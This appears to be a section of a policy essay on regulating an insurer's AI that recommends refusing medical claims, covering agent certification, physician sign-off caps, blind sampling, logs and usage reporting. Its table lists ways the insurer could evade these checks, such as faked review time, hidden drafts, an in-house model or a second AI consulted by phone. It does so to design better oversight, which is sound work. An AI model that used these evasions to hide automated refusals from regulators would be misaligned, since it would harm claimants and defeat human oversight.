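*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes certification for AI agents that operate a person's online accounts. A platform could not exclude a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could exclude one that failed to meet standards such as user authorisation, the user's power to revoke it, and reviewable records. Certification therefore also determines who can stop the agent. These conditions suit a purchase or booking, where the user's instructions define the task. The insurer also authorises its AI, but the claimants, who have the most reason to stop it, have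 no power to do so.

### The insurer under a full package

Suppose a state now imposes five measures on the insurer:

- The insurer is liable for wrongful refusals, and following the other rules is not a complete defence.
- A physician must sign every refusal, and none may sign more than 48 a day.
- Outside physicians decide 10,000 claims a year again, without seeing the AI's draft or the first decision.
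- The vendor's contract requires logs of approval times and changes to drafts.
- The AI provider reports the insurer's total usage.

If the AI recommends refusing 100,000 of the million claims, each of the ten physicians again has 40 to review a day, at 12 minutes per claim, so the insurer does not need to hire anyone. The AI approves the other 900,000 on its own, which the state openly permits.

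| Evasion | What catches it | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer dismisses eight physicians | The cap, because the other two would have 200 refusals a day | Nothing, if the signatures are genuine |
| A physician signs 40 refusals in five minutes | The logs | Software that holds each file open |
| Software holds each file open | The blind sample, if she never departs from the AI | A physician who reads and is always persuaded |
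| The insurer leaves claims undecided so as not to refuse them | Usage totals, if there are many more drafts than decisions | Short delays |
| The insurer runs its own model | The cap and the blind sample still apply | Logs that the insurer has altered |
| A subsidiary with few assets takes over the decisions | The cap and the blind sample still apply | Errors that nobody can afford to compensate |
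| A physician copies another AI's answers from her phone | Perhaps the blind sample | Disagreements that look like independent judgement |

The measures also support one another. A log that shows a two-second approval gives a patient evidence for a lawsuit, and the prospect of lawsuits gives the insurer a reason to examine its logs. Usage totals cannot show who decided a claim, but a regulator can compare them with the number of decisions. If the provider reports enough tokens for a million drafts and the insurer reports only 950,000 decisions, the regulator can ask about the other 50,000 drafts.

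The last evasion in the table is the hardest to detect. If the second AI makes different mistakes from the insurer's, the physician will sometimes reject the insurer's draft, and her record will resemble that of someone who makes her own judgments. She also makes too few queries to stand out in any usage total.

### The reviewer who is always persuaded

A physician can follow every rule in the package and still let the AI decide. She might study each file for 12 minutes, understand it and be able to notice an obvious error, but then read the AI's reasons and always find them convincing.

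The package might well identify her. Suppose half of the blind sample is claims that the AI recommended refusing, 20% of those are difficult, and accuracy on difficult claims is the same as before (95% for the AI and 90% for a physician alone). The outside physicians would then disagree with the AI on about 140 claims. Ten independent first reviewers would have sided with the outside physicians on about 50 of them, but ten who are always persuaded would have done so on none. The logs would show that these ten had spent enough time, and planted errors could show that they had read the files.

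But the regulator would have nothing to punish. Of the 100,000 claims that the AI recommends refusing, 20,000 are difficult, and physicians working alone would disagree with it on 2,800 of these. The AI is right in 1,900 of the disagreements and the physicians in 900. If the physicians always defer to the AI, they avoid 1,900 wrongful approvals but sign 900 wrongful refusals that they would not have made alone. A patient among the 900 would struggle to prove negligence against a physician who had studied the file and followed a system with a better record than the physician's own.

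The state could prohibit a refusal when two physicians, working separately and before seeing the AI's draft, both think the claim should be approved. On the same assumptions, this would stop about 1,000 refusals, and the physicians would be right in 810 of those cases. Humans would have real authority over those claims, and accuracy would improve. The second opinions would cost only about $70,000 a year, because a second physician would need to see only the 2,800 claims on which the first had disagreed with the draft.

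The first physician's opinion is harder to protect. She receives only claims that the AI recommends refusing, so she knows its recommendation before she opens the file, even if the software hides the draft. The second physician would know even more, because a file would reach her only if a colleague had disagreed with the AI. To hide this, the insurer would have to mix in claims that the AI recommends approving. Adding one such claim for every proposed refusal would create 100,000 more reviews a year for the first physicians alone, at a cost of about $2.5 million.
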